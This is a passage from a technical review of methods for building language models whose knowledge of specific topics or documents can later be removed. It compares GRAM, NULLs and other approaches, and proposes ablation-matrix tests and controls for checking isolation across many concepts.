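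| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering, after relearning | GRAM, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and both forgot more relative to the baseline as the models grew. Part of the improvement in the last two columns comes from the test, which always used about half a million tokens per topic. That was roughly a fifth of each topic's training text for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest.

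Larger models still know more about the removed topics in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge, even though the compute ratio falls. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM without the three modules performs on those topics like an ordinary model of the same size trained on about 42 billion tokens. At 50 million parameters, the equivalent is about 700 million tokens. The ratio falls because the baseline improves faster. A developer worried about what a model could help someone do would care about its absolute ability.

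At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score with its module on was misleadingly high. It scored 1.51, equivalent to training the baseline about 50% longer, while filtering scored 1.01. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they summed gradients. In the smaller runs, gradients from core text diluted the updates to the modules, so they sampled the restricted topics more often to compensate. The largest run used a corrected procedure but kept the extra sampling. A comparison at 200 million parameters supports this explanation: the correction alone raised the score for retained topics from 0.75 to 1.11 and left forgetting almost unchanged. They believe GRAM's proper score at 5 billion parameters would be close to filtering's. Each model with 2 billion or more parameters was trained only once.

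More thorough filtering can have a much larger effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to preserve biology. When they removed individual medical tokens, their largest model only matched an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute on medical text. Removing whole documents gave a factor of about 30, and GRAM's ratio of 0.42 corresponds to a factor of only 2.4. These factors are not directly comparable, because the two studies calculate compute differently and remove different topics. But Rathi and Radford searched the whole training set for medical content, while GRAM's labels covered only a few sources. Better labels might therefore improve GRAM more than a better routing rule would.

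### Entangled capabilities

Better labels would not help when restricted and permitted uses draw on the same facts, as virology and vaccine design do. Roland and colleagues call such capabilities *entangled*. Someone who is allowed to study vaccines but not dangerous pathogens has to receive either all of GRAM's virology module or none of it.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes entanglement to shared vocabulary and syntax. A request to fix a security flaw uses nearly the same words as a request to exploit it, so a model represents the two similarly in its early and middle layers, and they diverge mainly in later ones. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests the effect of entanglement by varying its degree in the model while holding the data and the unlearning method fixed. As its title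 indicates, removal does more collateral damage when the representations are more entangled.

In GRAM, entanglement can appear in two ways. If the core text already covers a topic, as with past eras, switching off that topic's module removes little knowledge of it. If a module has learned general knowledge that the core lacks, switching it off harms related subjects. The four real topics are different enough that this harm would be hard to see. A better test would put virology, immunology and vaccine design in separate modules of one model and remove each in turn.

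### From training text to a working assistant

All of these results measure how well a model predicts text. In their work on filtering, Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models to answer questions. The filtered models then scored near chance on two medical examinations, with no noticeable decline in biology or other subjects. This makes it plausible that a higher loss on a topic means less usable knowledge of it, but nobody has run the same tests on GRAM.

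It is also unknown whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. If that training used virology questions with the virology module on and let the core learn, the core could acquire some of the knowledge meant for the module. Freezing the core on such questions might prevent this, but could make the assistant less consistent. Roland and colleagues list instruction tuning as a question for future research. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

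Even completely removing a topic would not stop a capable model from learning it again from documents that a user supplies. One reply under the forum version of the post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues accepted this but argued that removal still helps, because the user would have to supply a great deal of material and the developer of a closed model could monitor it. Such monitoring would not work for a model that anyone can download and run privately.

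The number of topics is also limited. The four real subjects and 20 story topics are broad categories, each with its own labelled text and neurons. At the 800-million-parameter scale, a module has 49 million parameters, so 20 modules would add more parameters than the original model has. Several million sources could not each have their own module, so they would have to share neurons.

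## Overlapping masks for six million Wikipedia articles

GRAM gives every removable topic its own neurons. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes NULLs, a method that lets the sets of neurons overlap so that one model can have a set for each of Wikipedia's six million articles. NULLs assigns each article a random set of neurons from a common pool, and every neuron serves thousands of articles. To remove an article, a developer stops the model from using that article's set. The unit of removal is a *source*, either a single document or a group of documents.

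### From task masks to memorisation sinks

The idea of giving each task its own part of a network by switching off the rest comes from *continual learning*, the study of networks that learn one task after another. Training on a new task usually overwrites some of what the earlier tasks need. *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) avoids this by setting the smallest weights of a trained image network to zero, freezing the others, and training the freed weights on the next task. One network learned four tasks this way. With 75% of the weights freed each time, the network's errors on birds, cars and flowers were only 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points higher than those of separate networks. But each new task also uses the frozen weights of the earlier ones, so deleting the first task's weights would damage all the others. The network also eventually runs out of free weights.

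In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) left all the weights at their random starting values and learned only a *mask* for each task, a list of which weights to keep. The masks can overlap freely because the weights never change. One network learned 2,500 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Deleting a mask removes everything the network learned for that task, but because the weights are never trained, they contain nothing learned that the tasks could share.

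In 2018, Masse and colleagues did the reverse, training the weights and choosing each task's mask at random. *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) used this method with 80% of the hidden units off for each task. Any two tasks then share about a fifth of their active units and can interfere in those units. According to *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024), random masks performed poorly on their own but well when combined with a method that protects important weights. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) adds that such methods often assume the network is always given the identity of the current task.

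In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) applied random masks to language models, aiming to let a model learn from texts that recur in its training data without memorising them word for word. In each MLP block, some neurons were active on every text. The others, called *sinks*, were each active on only some texts. Each text's ID number determined which sinks it used, so every repetition used the same ones. After training, the team deleted all the sinks.

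They tested this on a model with about 344 million parameters, whose training data repeated each of 100 children's stories 128 times. Deleting the sinks raised the loss on those stories from near zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. On new stories, the model did about as well as one trained in the ordinary way. In larger models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters and trained mostly on web text, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the losses on repeated and new stories. The method failed when each text used 70% of the sinks. It still worked when up to 10% of the repetitions had wrong identifying numbers, but not when half did.

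### One mask for each article

The 2025 experiments removed all memorised text at once. NULLs uses the masks to remove one source at a time. In each MLP block, it multiplies the neurons' activations a by a mask m before the output weights W use them:

h′ = W(a ∘ m)

In the Wikipedia model, m is 1 for a *shared backbone* of 500 neurons and for 100 of the 8,000 sinks, and 0 for the other 7,900 sinks. A random number generator seeded with the article's title chooses the 100 sinks, so the same title always gives the same mask and nobody has to store six million masks. The attention layers and token embeddings have no masks and learn from every article.

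In each layer, two random sets of 100 sinks out of 8,000 have 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks in common on average, and about 28% of pairs have none. But with six million articles, the one that overlaps most with a given article will typically share about ten of its sinks. Each sink belongs to the masks of one article in 80, or about 75,000 articles.

Without overlap, the pool would have room for only 80 articles. With overlap, there are about 10²³² possible masks, but this number is a poor guide to how much the pool can store, since all the masks draw on the same weights. Every sink is shared by more than one article, and only the full combination of 100 sinks identifies an article. In the small network that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, each function likewise had its own combination of shared neurons.

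These figures apply to one layer. The larger models in the 2025 study used the same mask in every MLP layer. If NULLs does the same, two articles that share no sinks in one layer share none in any other. If each layer had its own random mask instead, almost every pair of articles would share sinks in at least one layer.

### Why a fact from one article settles in its sinks

General and article-specific facts separate without labels because some neurons learn from other texts more often than others. Suppose that training on an article adds 1 unit of support for a fact in the backbone and 1 unit in the article's sinks, and that each later text removes 0.001 units from the neurons it uses. After 800 other articles, the backbone keeps 0.2 units. Only about 10 of those articles used any given sink, so the sinks keep 0.99.

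When training returns to the article, the sinks already predict the fact well. The small remaining error does little to make the backbone relearn the fact, so the backbone's own trace of it continues to fade. This resembles absorption in gradient routing. The backbone does retain a fact that appears in many articles, because it trains on all of them and each one strengthens the trace.

In 2025, Ghosal and colleagues proved a version of this for a single linear layer in which only the output weights learn. Training takes N steps, k of them on a repeated text. The step size is γ, the similarity between this text's activations and those of other texts is ε, and the sinks are active on a share p of the other texts. The support for the text's next token is then bounded as follows:

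backbone ≤ γk(1 − c) − γ(N − k)εc

sinks ≥ γk(1 − C) − γ(N − k)pεC

Here c and C are the lowest and highest probabilities that the layer can give to a token. In both lines, the first term is what the text itself adds and the second is what other texts take away. This loss is multiplied by p only in the sinks, and p is 0.0125 in the Wikipedia model. The proof has a gap, because it defines ε as the smallest similarity to any other text, but the bound for the sinks requires the largest. Very similar texts could therefore erase more from the sinks than the formula allows.

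An experiment that repeated one story every 40 training steps supports the general account. In an ordinary model, the loss on the story kept rising between repetitions and falling again. In a model with sinks, the swings were smaller later in training and the loss stayed lower.

The same study also tested letting repeated stories update only the memorisation neurons, much as in gradient routing. The model learned more slowly, and the other neurons came to depend on the memorisation neurons, so deleting the memorisation neurons also harmed predictions on new stories. Masks that change make this dependence less likely, because the backbone has to work with many different sets of sinks.

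### Withholding a mask or deleting its sinks

A NULLs model chooses a mask for each prompt by comparing the prompt's embedding with the average embedding of every source and using the mask of the closest source. To remove an article, the developer takes it off the list of sources, and prompts about it then use the next closest article's mask. All other prompts give exactly the same output as before, because their masks and the model's weights haven't changed. A developer can withhold any number of masks this way.

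Withholding a mask controls access to knowledge but does not delete it from the weights. Anyone who has the weights, the article's title and the random number generator can rebuild the mask and switch the sinks back on. Withholding the mask may therefore be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but not for one that releases the weights.

Ghosal and colleagues also describe, but do not test, permanent removal, which sets the weights of an article's sinks to zero. Overlap becomes a serious problem with this method. Each deletion removes 100 of the 8,000 sinks in every layer, so after n independent deletions, (79/80)ⁿ of the pool remains. The table shows values calculated from the published settings, not measurements.

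| Articles deleted | Share of the pool lost | Average sinks left per remaining article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 98.75 |
| 10 | 12% | 88 |
| 55 | 50% | 50 |
| 100 | 72% | 28 |
| 366 | 99% | 1 |

The pool can support millions of masks but only a few dozen permanent deletions. After the first deletion, each remaining article loses about one sink on average, which ordinary tests would probably not detect. After 55 deletions, half the pool is gone, although the developer has removed fewer than one article in 100,000. With 100 sinks per article, each layer would need about 1.4 million sinks, 180 times as many as it has, to keep half the pool after 10,000 deletions.

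### Removing one Wikipedia article

To test removal by withholding, the team trained a one-billion-parameter model on seven passes through Wikipedia, about 32 billion tokens. When a block of training text contained parts of several articles, they prevented attention between them.

They measured knowledge with the *truth ratio*, a measure that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, introduced for a test in which models learn about 200 invented authors and then have to forget some of them. In the version for NULLs, it is

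truth ratio = P(right answer) / average P(wrong answer)

Each P is the probability of an answer given the question, adjusted for the answer's length. The right answer is a paraphrase, so a model does not score well merely by repeating a memorised sentence. If the right answer has a probability of 0.30 and the wrong ones average 0.10, the ratio is 3. The original measure inverts this ratio and would give one third.

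Ghosal and colleagues count a fact as known if the ratio is above 1. This is a lenient standard, because the right answer only has to be more probable than the average wrong answer. If the right answer has a probability of 0.30, one wrong answer has 0.50 and four others have 0.10 each, the ratio is 1.67, even though the model gives the highest probability to a wrong answer.

An AI model, GPT-5, turned factual sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions with plausible wrong answers. The researchers then searched for facts that occur in more than one article and sorted all the facts into three groups:

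- *Shared facts* appear in several articles.
- *Unique facts* appear in one article, and a model retrained without that article gets them wrong.
- *Inferred facts* also appear in only one article, but the retrained model gets them right anyway, presumably by working them out from other knowledge.

Inferred facts are important for a fair test. A method that removed them too would delete more than the article had contributed.

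The first comparison used 200 random facts that appear in several articles and 200 that appear in only one. For each fact, the team ran the model with the mask of the article it came from, then with the mask of the next closest article. The truth ratios of shared facts hardly changed. Most ratios for facts from a single article fell towards zero, although some remained high.

Comparison with the retrained reference model helps explain the exceptions. When the article's mask was withheld, the average truth ratio dropped sharply for unique facts but held steady for inferred and shared facts. All three averages were close to the retrained model's. The facts that survived removal were therefore largely ones a model could know without the article. Few of the methods in earlier sections had to separate what one document contributed from what closely related documents also contain.

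But averages can hide differences. Maini and colleagues use a statistical test to compare a model's whole distribution of truth ratios with that of a retrained model. None of the methods they tried could pass this test without making the model much worse. Ghosal and colleagues compare averages with those of the retrained model and do not report this test for NULLs.

They also applied two unlearning methods to ordinary models, for up to five passes over the target article. *Gradient ascent* changes the weights to raise the loss on the article. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also trains the model to give the article's text a lower probability. Facts from similar articles faded at about the same rate as facts from the target article. Maini and colleagues found that methods which also train on data the model should retain do better than gradient ascent alone, so these two are not the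 strongest competitors. But NULLs has a structural advantage here, because withholding a mask changes no weights.

These tests gave the model the correct article's mask, so they do not measure how often it would find the right mask from a prompt. This could matter a great deal in ordinary use, because there are six million candidates and many are similar. The model also uses only one article's sinks at a time, so it cannot draw on both articles' sinks to answer a question that combines facts specific to each. Ghosal and colleagues leave such questions to future work.

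### Removing the Harry Potter books

A second experiment tested a larger source. The team trained another model with one billion parameters on 3.8 billion tokens from web text and all seven Harry Potter books. A clustering program sorted the web text into 5,000 groups by meaning, each with its own mask, and the books formed one more group. The team compared this model with one of the same size trained only on the web text.

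With the Harry Potter mask, the model had a lower loss on the books than the reference and a higher truth ratio on 200 questions about them. With the next closest mask, it matched the reference on both measures. When given the opening sentence of the first book, the model with the Harry Potter mask mentioned Hogwarts and Madame Maxime, neither of which was in the prompt. With the other mask, it wrote about a city council meeting.

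Two attacks tested whether the books were still accessible. In the first, a program searched for short, often meaningless prompts that would make the model reproduce passages from the books. The score was the length of the passage divided by the length of the shortest prompt that produced it, so a 30-token passage produced by a 10-token prompt would score 3. The model with the mask withheld scored about the same as the reference.

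The second attack tested relearning by training each model on part of the books and measuring its loss on another part. The model without its Harry Potter mask relearned at about the same rate as the reference, which was never trained on the books. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books with NPO recovered within 10 training steps. This is good evidence that the backbone and the other masks held little specific knowledge of the books. The test doesn't cover an attacker who can choose the mask, because that attacker would need no training.

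### How much an article's sinks can hold

The size of the pool might affect both how much the model remembers and how completely it forgets. To separate these effects, the researchers trained more models on a quarter of Wikipedia and tested them on facts that appear in only one article.

They first varied the size of the pool while keeping the number of sinks per article fixed. The *overlap ratio*, the number of sinks per article divided by the number in the pool, is 0.0125 in the main model. A smaller pool raises this ratio, so more articles use each sink. At higher ratios, the model retained less knowledge when the right mask was on. With the mask withheld, it also showed slightly more knowledge than a retrained model, which suggests that a little had leaked into the backbone. This gap remained small at every ratio they tried.

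They then gave each article more sinks while keeping the ratio fixed. With the right mask on, the average truth ratio rose from about 1 at 50 sinks to about 5.8 at 250. Without the mask, it showed no consistent change, so better memory did not make removal less complete.

If the ratio is fixed, the pool has to grow with the number of sinks per article. At the main model's ratio, 50 sinks need a pool of 4,000 and 250 need a pool of 20,000, so the gain in memory also reflects a larger model. The average truth ratio is also a poor guide to the typical fact, because truth ratios have no upper limit and a few very high ones can raise the average considerably.

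After 55 permanent deletions, the remaining articles would have an average of 50 sinks each, and the models trained with 50 barely preferred right answers to wrong ones. Losing half of the 100 sinks a model has learned to use is not the same as training it with 50, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better.

Isolation did not seem to make the model less capable in general. NULLs remembered facts from single articles about as well as a standard transformer of the same size, and averaged 56.0% on four benchmarks, compared with the transformer's 55.5%. These benchmarks would not detect subtle damage in models this weak. The two models scored 53% and 51% on Winogrande, where guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%.

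### Six million masks and a few hundred tested facts

Ghosal and colleagues write that NULLs scales to Wikipedia's six million articles and isolates each as an independent source. They trained six million masks in one model, far more than the number of regions in any other method covered so far, but their evidence on removal comes from samples. The 400 facts in the first comparison came from at most 400 articles, or one in 15,000. Ghosal and colleagues do not report how many articles they removed.

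A random sample of this size is enough to show how a typical fact behaves. It would easily miss rare failures, such as an article whose mask overlaps heavily with that of a closely related article. The Harry Potter experiment removed one source out of 5,001.

They also report no test in which they removed many articles together. Removing unrelated articles should cause no difficulty, because withholding one mask does not affect the others. Removing related articles might, because of the same mechanism that makes NULLs work. Suppose ten articles state the same fact about a virus, and a developer withholds all ten masks. The backbone probably learned the fact from the repetition and would retain it, whereas a model retrained without those articles might never have been trained on it. Preserving shared facts is useful when a developer wants to remove one article, but it is a flaw when the developer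 wants to remove the whole subject.

A source is therefore not the same as a concept. An article about a virus contains grammar, geography and general biology as well as virology, and most virology is in other articles. The Harry Potter books were easier to remove partly because all seven had the same mask, so information about a character who appears in every book could be stored in one set of sinks. If each book had been a separate source, the backbone would probably have learned more of what the books have in common.

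A developer who wants to be able to remove virology could group all virology texts into one source, but only before training. Because each document belongs to only one source, the developer could then not remove one virology article on its own. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that copyright claims may require sources defined by publisher or author, while privacy requests may require each document to be its own source. Even single-document sources may not suit a person who appears in 40 articles and wants to be removed from the model. Facts that recur across those articles are the most likely to be stored in the backbone, and masks cannot remove them from there.

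A related problem arises when the same passage appears on several websites under different source names, because each copy trains a different set of sinks while the backbone trains on all of them. In the 2025 experiments, Ghosal and colleagues found that memorised text was harder to isolate when its repetitions often had inconsistent identifying numbers. Web text contains many copies and quotations, so finding them may be as important as designing the masks.

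As with GRAM, it is unclear whether the separation would survive the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Ghosal and colleagues suggest adding a term to the loss to preserve the separation, but have not yet tried this.

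## How to test isolation as the number of concepts grows

Ghosal and colleagues trained six million masks in one model but tested only a few hundred facts. Most other teams removed a single region from each network, so few results show how well isolation holds when one network has many removable regions. Each team also chose its own measures, which makes the results hard to compare. A common test could work for every method, because each one leaves the developer with a region to remove and a network to examine afterwards.

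### The ablation matrix

The test starts with a table that has a row for each region and a column for each concept. To fill in a row, a researcher removes that region alone and measures how much the loss rises on every concept. Diagonal entries show the harm to the region's own concept. All other entries show damage elsewhere. Here are three invented networks, each with regions for chess, virology and vaccines:

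| Network | Region removed | Chess | Virology | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Chess | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Virology | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| | Vaccines | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Shared core | Chess | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| | Virology | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| | Vaccines | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| One interfering pair | Chess | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Virology | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| | Vaccines | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

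In the second network, every removal harms every concept, probably because all three regions include parts that the whole network needs. Removing only the parts the regions share would confirm this. In the third network, removing virology damages vaccines, while removing vaccines hardly affects virology, so both directions need testing.

A model retrained without virology texts might show the same rise of 0.8, so the rise is not necessarily a failure of isolation. The ideal matrix is the one that retrained reference models would produce, and it may have nonzero off-diagonal entries.

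### One hundred concepts

A matrix for 100 concepts has 10,000 entries, 9,900 of them off the diagonal. Filling it in takes 100 ablations with 100 tests each, which is feasible. *I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026) produced matrices of this size for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator. The study separately removed each of 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes with each of three unlearning methods, producing 900 altered models and 360,000 images. These methods retrain the model instead of switching off a region, but the matrix has the same meaning.

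Removing a person usually harmed images of that person most. Damage to other concepts was hard to predict, and none of four similarity measures predicted it well for all subjects and methods. In one of the better cases, the correlation was −0.28, so similarity explained about 8% of the variation. With one method, the scene most similar to the removed one was among the five worst damaged in 56 of 100 removals, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Similar concepts are therefore the first to check for damage, but testing only those would miss much of it.

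The matrix also depends on which examples the developer uses to protect other concepts. In a small experiment, Benitez Pereira and colleagues removed "football field" and measured how well images of ten scenes still matched their prompts. With the standard set of protected scenes, the score for indoor basketball courts fell by 12.4 points, more than the 9.9-point fall for football fields. The basketball score fell by 0.1 points when they protected only sports scenes, and by 15.5 when they protected none. A developer who tests only protected concepts will therefore get a matrix that is too favourable.

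Single removals are only the beginning, since 100 concepts form 4,950 pairs and 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 10³⁰. Nobody can test them all.

### Estimating joint effects from random sets

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 on chess. Removing region A raises it to 2.1, and so does removing region B, but removing both raises it to 3.0. If the effects added up, the loss would be 2.2. The extra 0.8 is the *interaction* between A and B, which might arise because both regions hold a copy of the same knowledge.

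Researchers can estimate such effects by removing random sets of regions and fitting a regression, as Bair and colleagues did for single effects of attention heads. For each tested concept, the regression is

loss = b + Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ cᵢₖzᵢzₖ

Here zᵢ is 1 if region i is off and 0 if it is on, aᵢ is the effect of removing region i alone, and cᵢₖ is the interaction between regions i and k. With 100 regions there are 5,051 unknowns, so an ordinary regression needs at least 5,051 sets, no fewer than testing every pair. If only about 20 of the effects matter, a sparse regression such as Lasso needs roughly 20·log(5,050/20) ≈ 111 sets, up to a constant factor. We can run all 100 tests on each ablated model, so all 100 regressions can use the same sets.

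Choosing how many regions to turn off at once involves a compromise. If each region has a 10% chance of being off, a given pair is off together in about 10 of 1,000 random sets. A 50% chance raises this to about 250, but a model that has lost half of its concepts may behave quite differently from one that has lost two.

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, recommends fitting single effects first and checking their predictions on sets left out of the regression. Pair terms are worth adding only if they reduce the remaining error. For refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, single effects explained 98.3% of the variation in new sets after calibration, and pair terms did not detectably improve the predictions. However, a name-completion task in GPT-2 small required an interaction between two groups of heads.

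Finding interactions among more than two regions takes many more runs. Butler and colleagues report that an earlier method needed about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five of 100 parts of an input. ProxySPEX uses the fact that large interactions among several parts usually come with large ones among fewer parts, so it needs about a tenth as many runs.

All of these shortcuts can fail when a network has backup parts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attention heads in GPT-2 small that help choose the right name at the end of a sentence. The right name normally scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and removing the three heads changes this gap by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

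Gong and colleagues find backup heads by removing the main heads and then remeasuring the effect of every other head. They prove that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, however many heads each interaction involves. A developer who expects to remove ten particular topics together could likewise remove those ten and then remeasure the other 90 rows.

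A regression can show an interaction between two regions that share nothing. If removing either region already raises the chess loss to that of a model that never saw chess, removing both can hardly raise it further, so the interaction term will be large and negative.

### Hundreds of false alarms

Each entry in the matrix is an average over a limited sample of text, so some entries will suggest damage by chance. If no removal harms any other concept and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the 9,900 off-diagonal tests will still falsely flag about 495 pairs as damaged. All the tests in a column use the same texts, so false alarms may also cluster in one column and make that concept look especially vulnerable.

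Méloux and colleagues named their critique of interpretability research after a demonstration of this problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of tests found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so an entry counts as damage only if its p-value is below 0.000005. This avoids false alarms but misses moderate damage, and so makes isolation look better than it is. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged entries. Retesting flagged entries on new texts also helps, since only about 25 of 495 false alarms would recur.

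A claim of isolation needs a tolerance fixed in advance, such as a rise in loss of 0.02, and enough text to show that the true damage is smaller. Finding no significant damage is not evidence of isolation, because a test on very little text would find none anywhere. Small rises in loss can also accumulate. If removing each of 99 other regions raises the loss on chess by 0.02 and the effects add up, removing all 99 raises it by about 2.0, more than removing the chess region does in the invented networks.

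### What changes when the number rises

Going from 10 concepts to 100 in a network of fixed size, with a fixed amount of text, gives each concept a tenth of the neurons and a tenth of the text. Enlarging both keeps those amounts constant but produces a larger model, which may suffer less interference for that reason alone. Choosing more concepts from the same field also makes neighbouring concepts more alike. When Roland and colleagues went from 4 to 20 topics, for example, each topic had less text. Seven factors therefore need separate comparisons:

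| Factor | Possible comparison | Keep constant |
|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 10, 30 and 100 | Neurons and text per concept |
| Similarity | Related and unrelated concepts | Number of concepts |
| Text per concept | 1 and 10 million tokens | Neurons per concept |
| Capacity per concept | 50 and 500 neurons per layer | Text and share of neurons in common |
| Overlap | 0%, 1% and 10% of neurons in common | Neurons per region |
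| Label quality | All labels, half of them, or errors on certain kinds of text | The texts themselves |
| Model size | Cores of two or three sizes | Neurons and text per concept |

To measure the effect of the number of concepts alone, a researcher can include the same ten concepts in every model and compare only the rows and columns for those ten. The effect of overlap is harder to separate from the effect of model size. Ghosal and colleagues increased overlap by shrinking the common pool of neurons, which also made the model smaller.

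A test must deliberately vary how similar its concepts are, because a random list contains few that are very similar. *ImageNetConfuse5*, a benchmark in *Forget Many, Forget Right* (2026), has five groups of similar-looking images. In each group, a method must remove two concepts and preserve the other three.

Testing all combinations of seven factors at two levels each would take 128 models. Changing one factor at a time from a standard setting takes eight models but misses combined effects, such as bad labels doing the most harm when concepts are similar.

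### Controls

Removing *random regions* of the same size and type shows how much damage any removal does. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) shows why this comparison is necessary. It ranked the attention heads of Geneformer, a model of gene activity, by how well they seemed to capture which genes regulate others. Removing 20 random heads did more harm than removing the top-ranked ones.

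*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) draws five random sets of heads at each size, which is enough for a rough average but not for a strict test. Méloux and colleagues give the p-value as (1 + r)/(B + 1), where B is the number of random controls and r is the number that score at least as high as the real result. With five controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Testing 100 diagonal entries at the 0.05 level with Bonferroni's correction requires at least 1,999 random regions, although the same pool can be used for every row if all regions have the same size.

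*Untrained networks* show which results a method produces when there is nothing to find. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to read sentiment from every layer of BERT, an early language model. All the probes did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports similar results for sparse autoencoders in many settings. Ablating an untrained network reveals little, since it has no skills to lose, so these networks are more useful for checking searches and descriptions. If a search finds equally distinct regions for chess and virology in a network with random weights, finding them in the trained network is not evidence that training isolated the two concepts.

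*Retrained references* take too much compute to produce for all 100 concepts, so they should be produced for a random sample. If all ten concepts in a sample of ten pass, the failure rate among all the concepts could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Each sampled concept should also get a relearning test.

*Facts with a second source* should survive when one source is deleted, like the shared facts in Ghosal and colleagues' tests. *DUSK* (2025) provides a benchmark for this in which every document contains both shared and unique facts. It catches methods that remove too much, which would look successful if judged only by their high loss on the deleted document.

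*Planted knowledge* checks whether the test can identify the right region. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) took personal data for 1,200 fictional people from an existing synthetic dataset and divided the people into six groups. Each group's data trained only its own 5% of the eligible weights, which made up most of the model. The study then applied unlearning methods to three of the groups and compared the weights that changed with those assigned to the groups. A score of 0.5 means targeting no better than chance, and 1 means perfect targeting.

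The best of three existing methods scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller of the two models, though its outputs suggested strong forgetting. A simple method that was given the planted locations scored 0.915 and leaked the fewest addresses after further training. But for phone and licence numbers, the best existing method was equally robust to that training.

Knowing where a fact is stored may not show where to intervene. In *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), a search identified where planted facts were stored in 17 of 18 pairs, but the storage location was the better place to unlearn them in only 17 of 36 cases. The matrix therefore has to measure the results of a removal, even when the search is accurate.

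Finally, the whole procedure needs to be repeated with different random seeds. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) repeated its own search this way, and more than three quarters of the selected modules came from the same layers each time. Agreement on layers is weaker than agreement on regions. For removal, it matters most whether the different regions produce the same matrix.

### Benchmarks that remove many targets

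Unlearning benchmarks increasingly include several targets, all at once or in a sequence of requests. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) introduced one of the longest sequences, with up to 300 requests. Their benchmark, PCH, contains 600 invented texts of three kinds: personal information, copyrighted material and harmful content. They randomly split the texts into a forget set and a retain set, and fine-tuned a reference model on only the retain set.

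The forgetting score is 1 − |F/F_ref − 1|, or zero if that is negative. F measures how well the model reproduces the removed texts, and F_ref is the same measure for the reference. If F_ref is 0.40, a model with an F of 0.30 and one with an F of 0.50 both get a forgetting score of 0.75, so forgetting too much lowers the score as much as forgetting too little. The retention score applies the same formula to the retained texts. The table gives forgetting scores for Llama-3-8B, with retention scores in brackets.

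| Method | 60 requests | 180 requests | 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.90 (0.88) | 0.75 (0.72) | 0.73 (0.71) |
| O³ | 0.93 (0.90) | 0.73 (0.68) | 0.64 (0.63) |
| NPO with a retention term | 0.66 (0.68) | 0.64 (0.65) | 0.59 (0.60) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |

O³, which uses LoRA adapters, was slightly ahead after 60 requests but behind after 300, so a short test can rank methods in the wrong order. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the decline to requests with overlapping text, which repeatedly lower the probability of the same common words. FIT filters out such repetition and changes only the quarter of layers most relevant to each request. The decline is not inevitable, since FIT's forgetting score in Qwen3-14B fell from 0.89 to 0.75 after 120 requests but was back at 0.89 after 300.

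After 300 requests with FIT, the Llama model scored 65.6 on MMLU, compared with 66.0 for the reference, even though its retention score had fallen to 0.71. A general test like MMLU would have missed most of the damage. But the retention score is also an average, so it does not show which request damaged which text.

Removing many targets at once is also difficult. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) erased 5, 10, 15 and 20 objects from image generators and found that existing methods performed worse as the number rose, while its own method's performance declined much more slowly. In *PEBench* (2025), which covers models that process both images and text, one method's score for forgetting people fell from 100 to 36 when it also had to remove events.

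Other sequences are much shorter. *CURaTE* (2026), for example, removes 30 people in ten stages. *ICU-Bench* (2026) describes earlier benchmarks for image-and-text models as mainly static or small. Testing isolation requires removing many concepts and reporting the damage for each pair of concepts. Benitez Pereira and colleagues report damage by pair but remove one concept at a time. PCH removes hundreds of concepts but averages the damage.

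### A protocol for 100 concepts

The following procedure would work for regions that a search found as well as for regions that a developer assigned:

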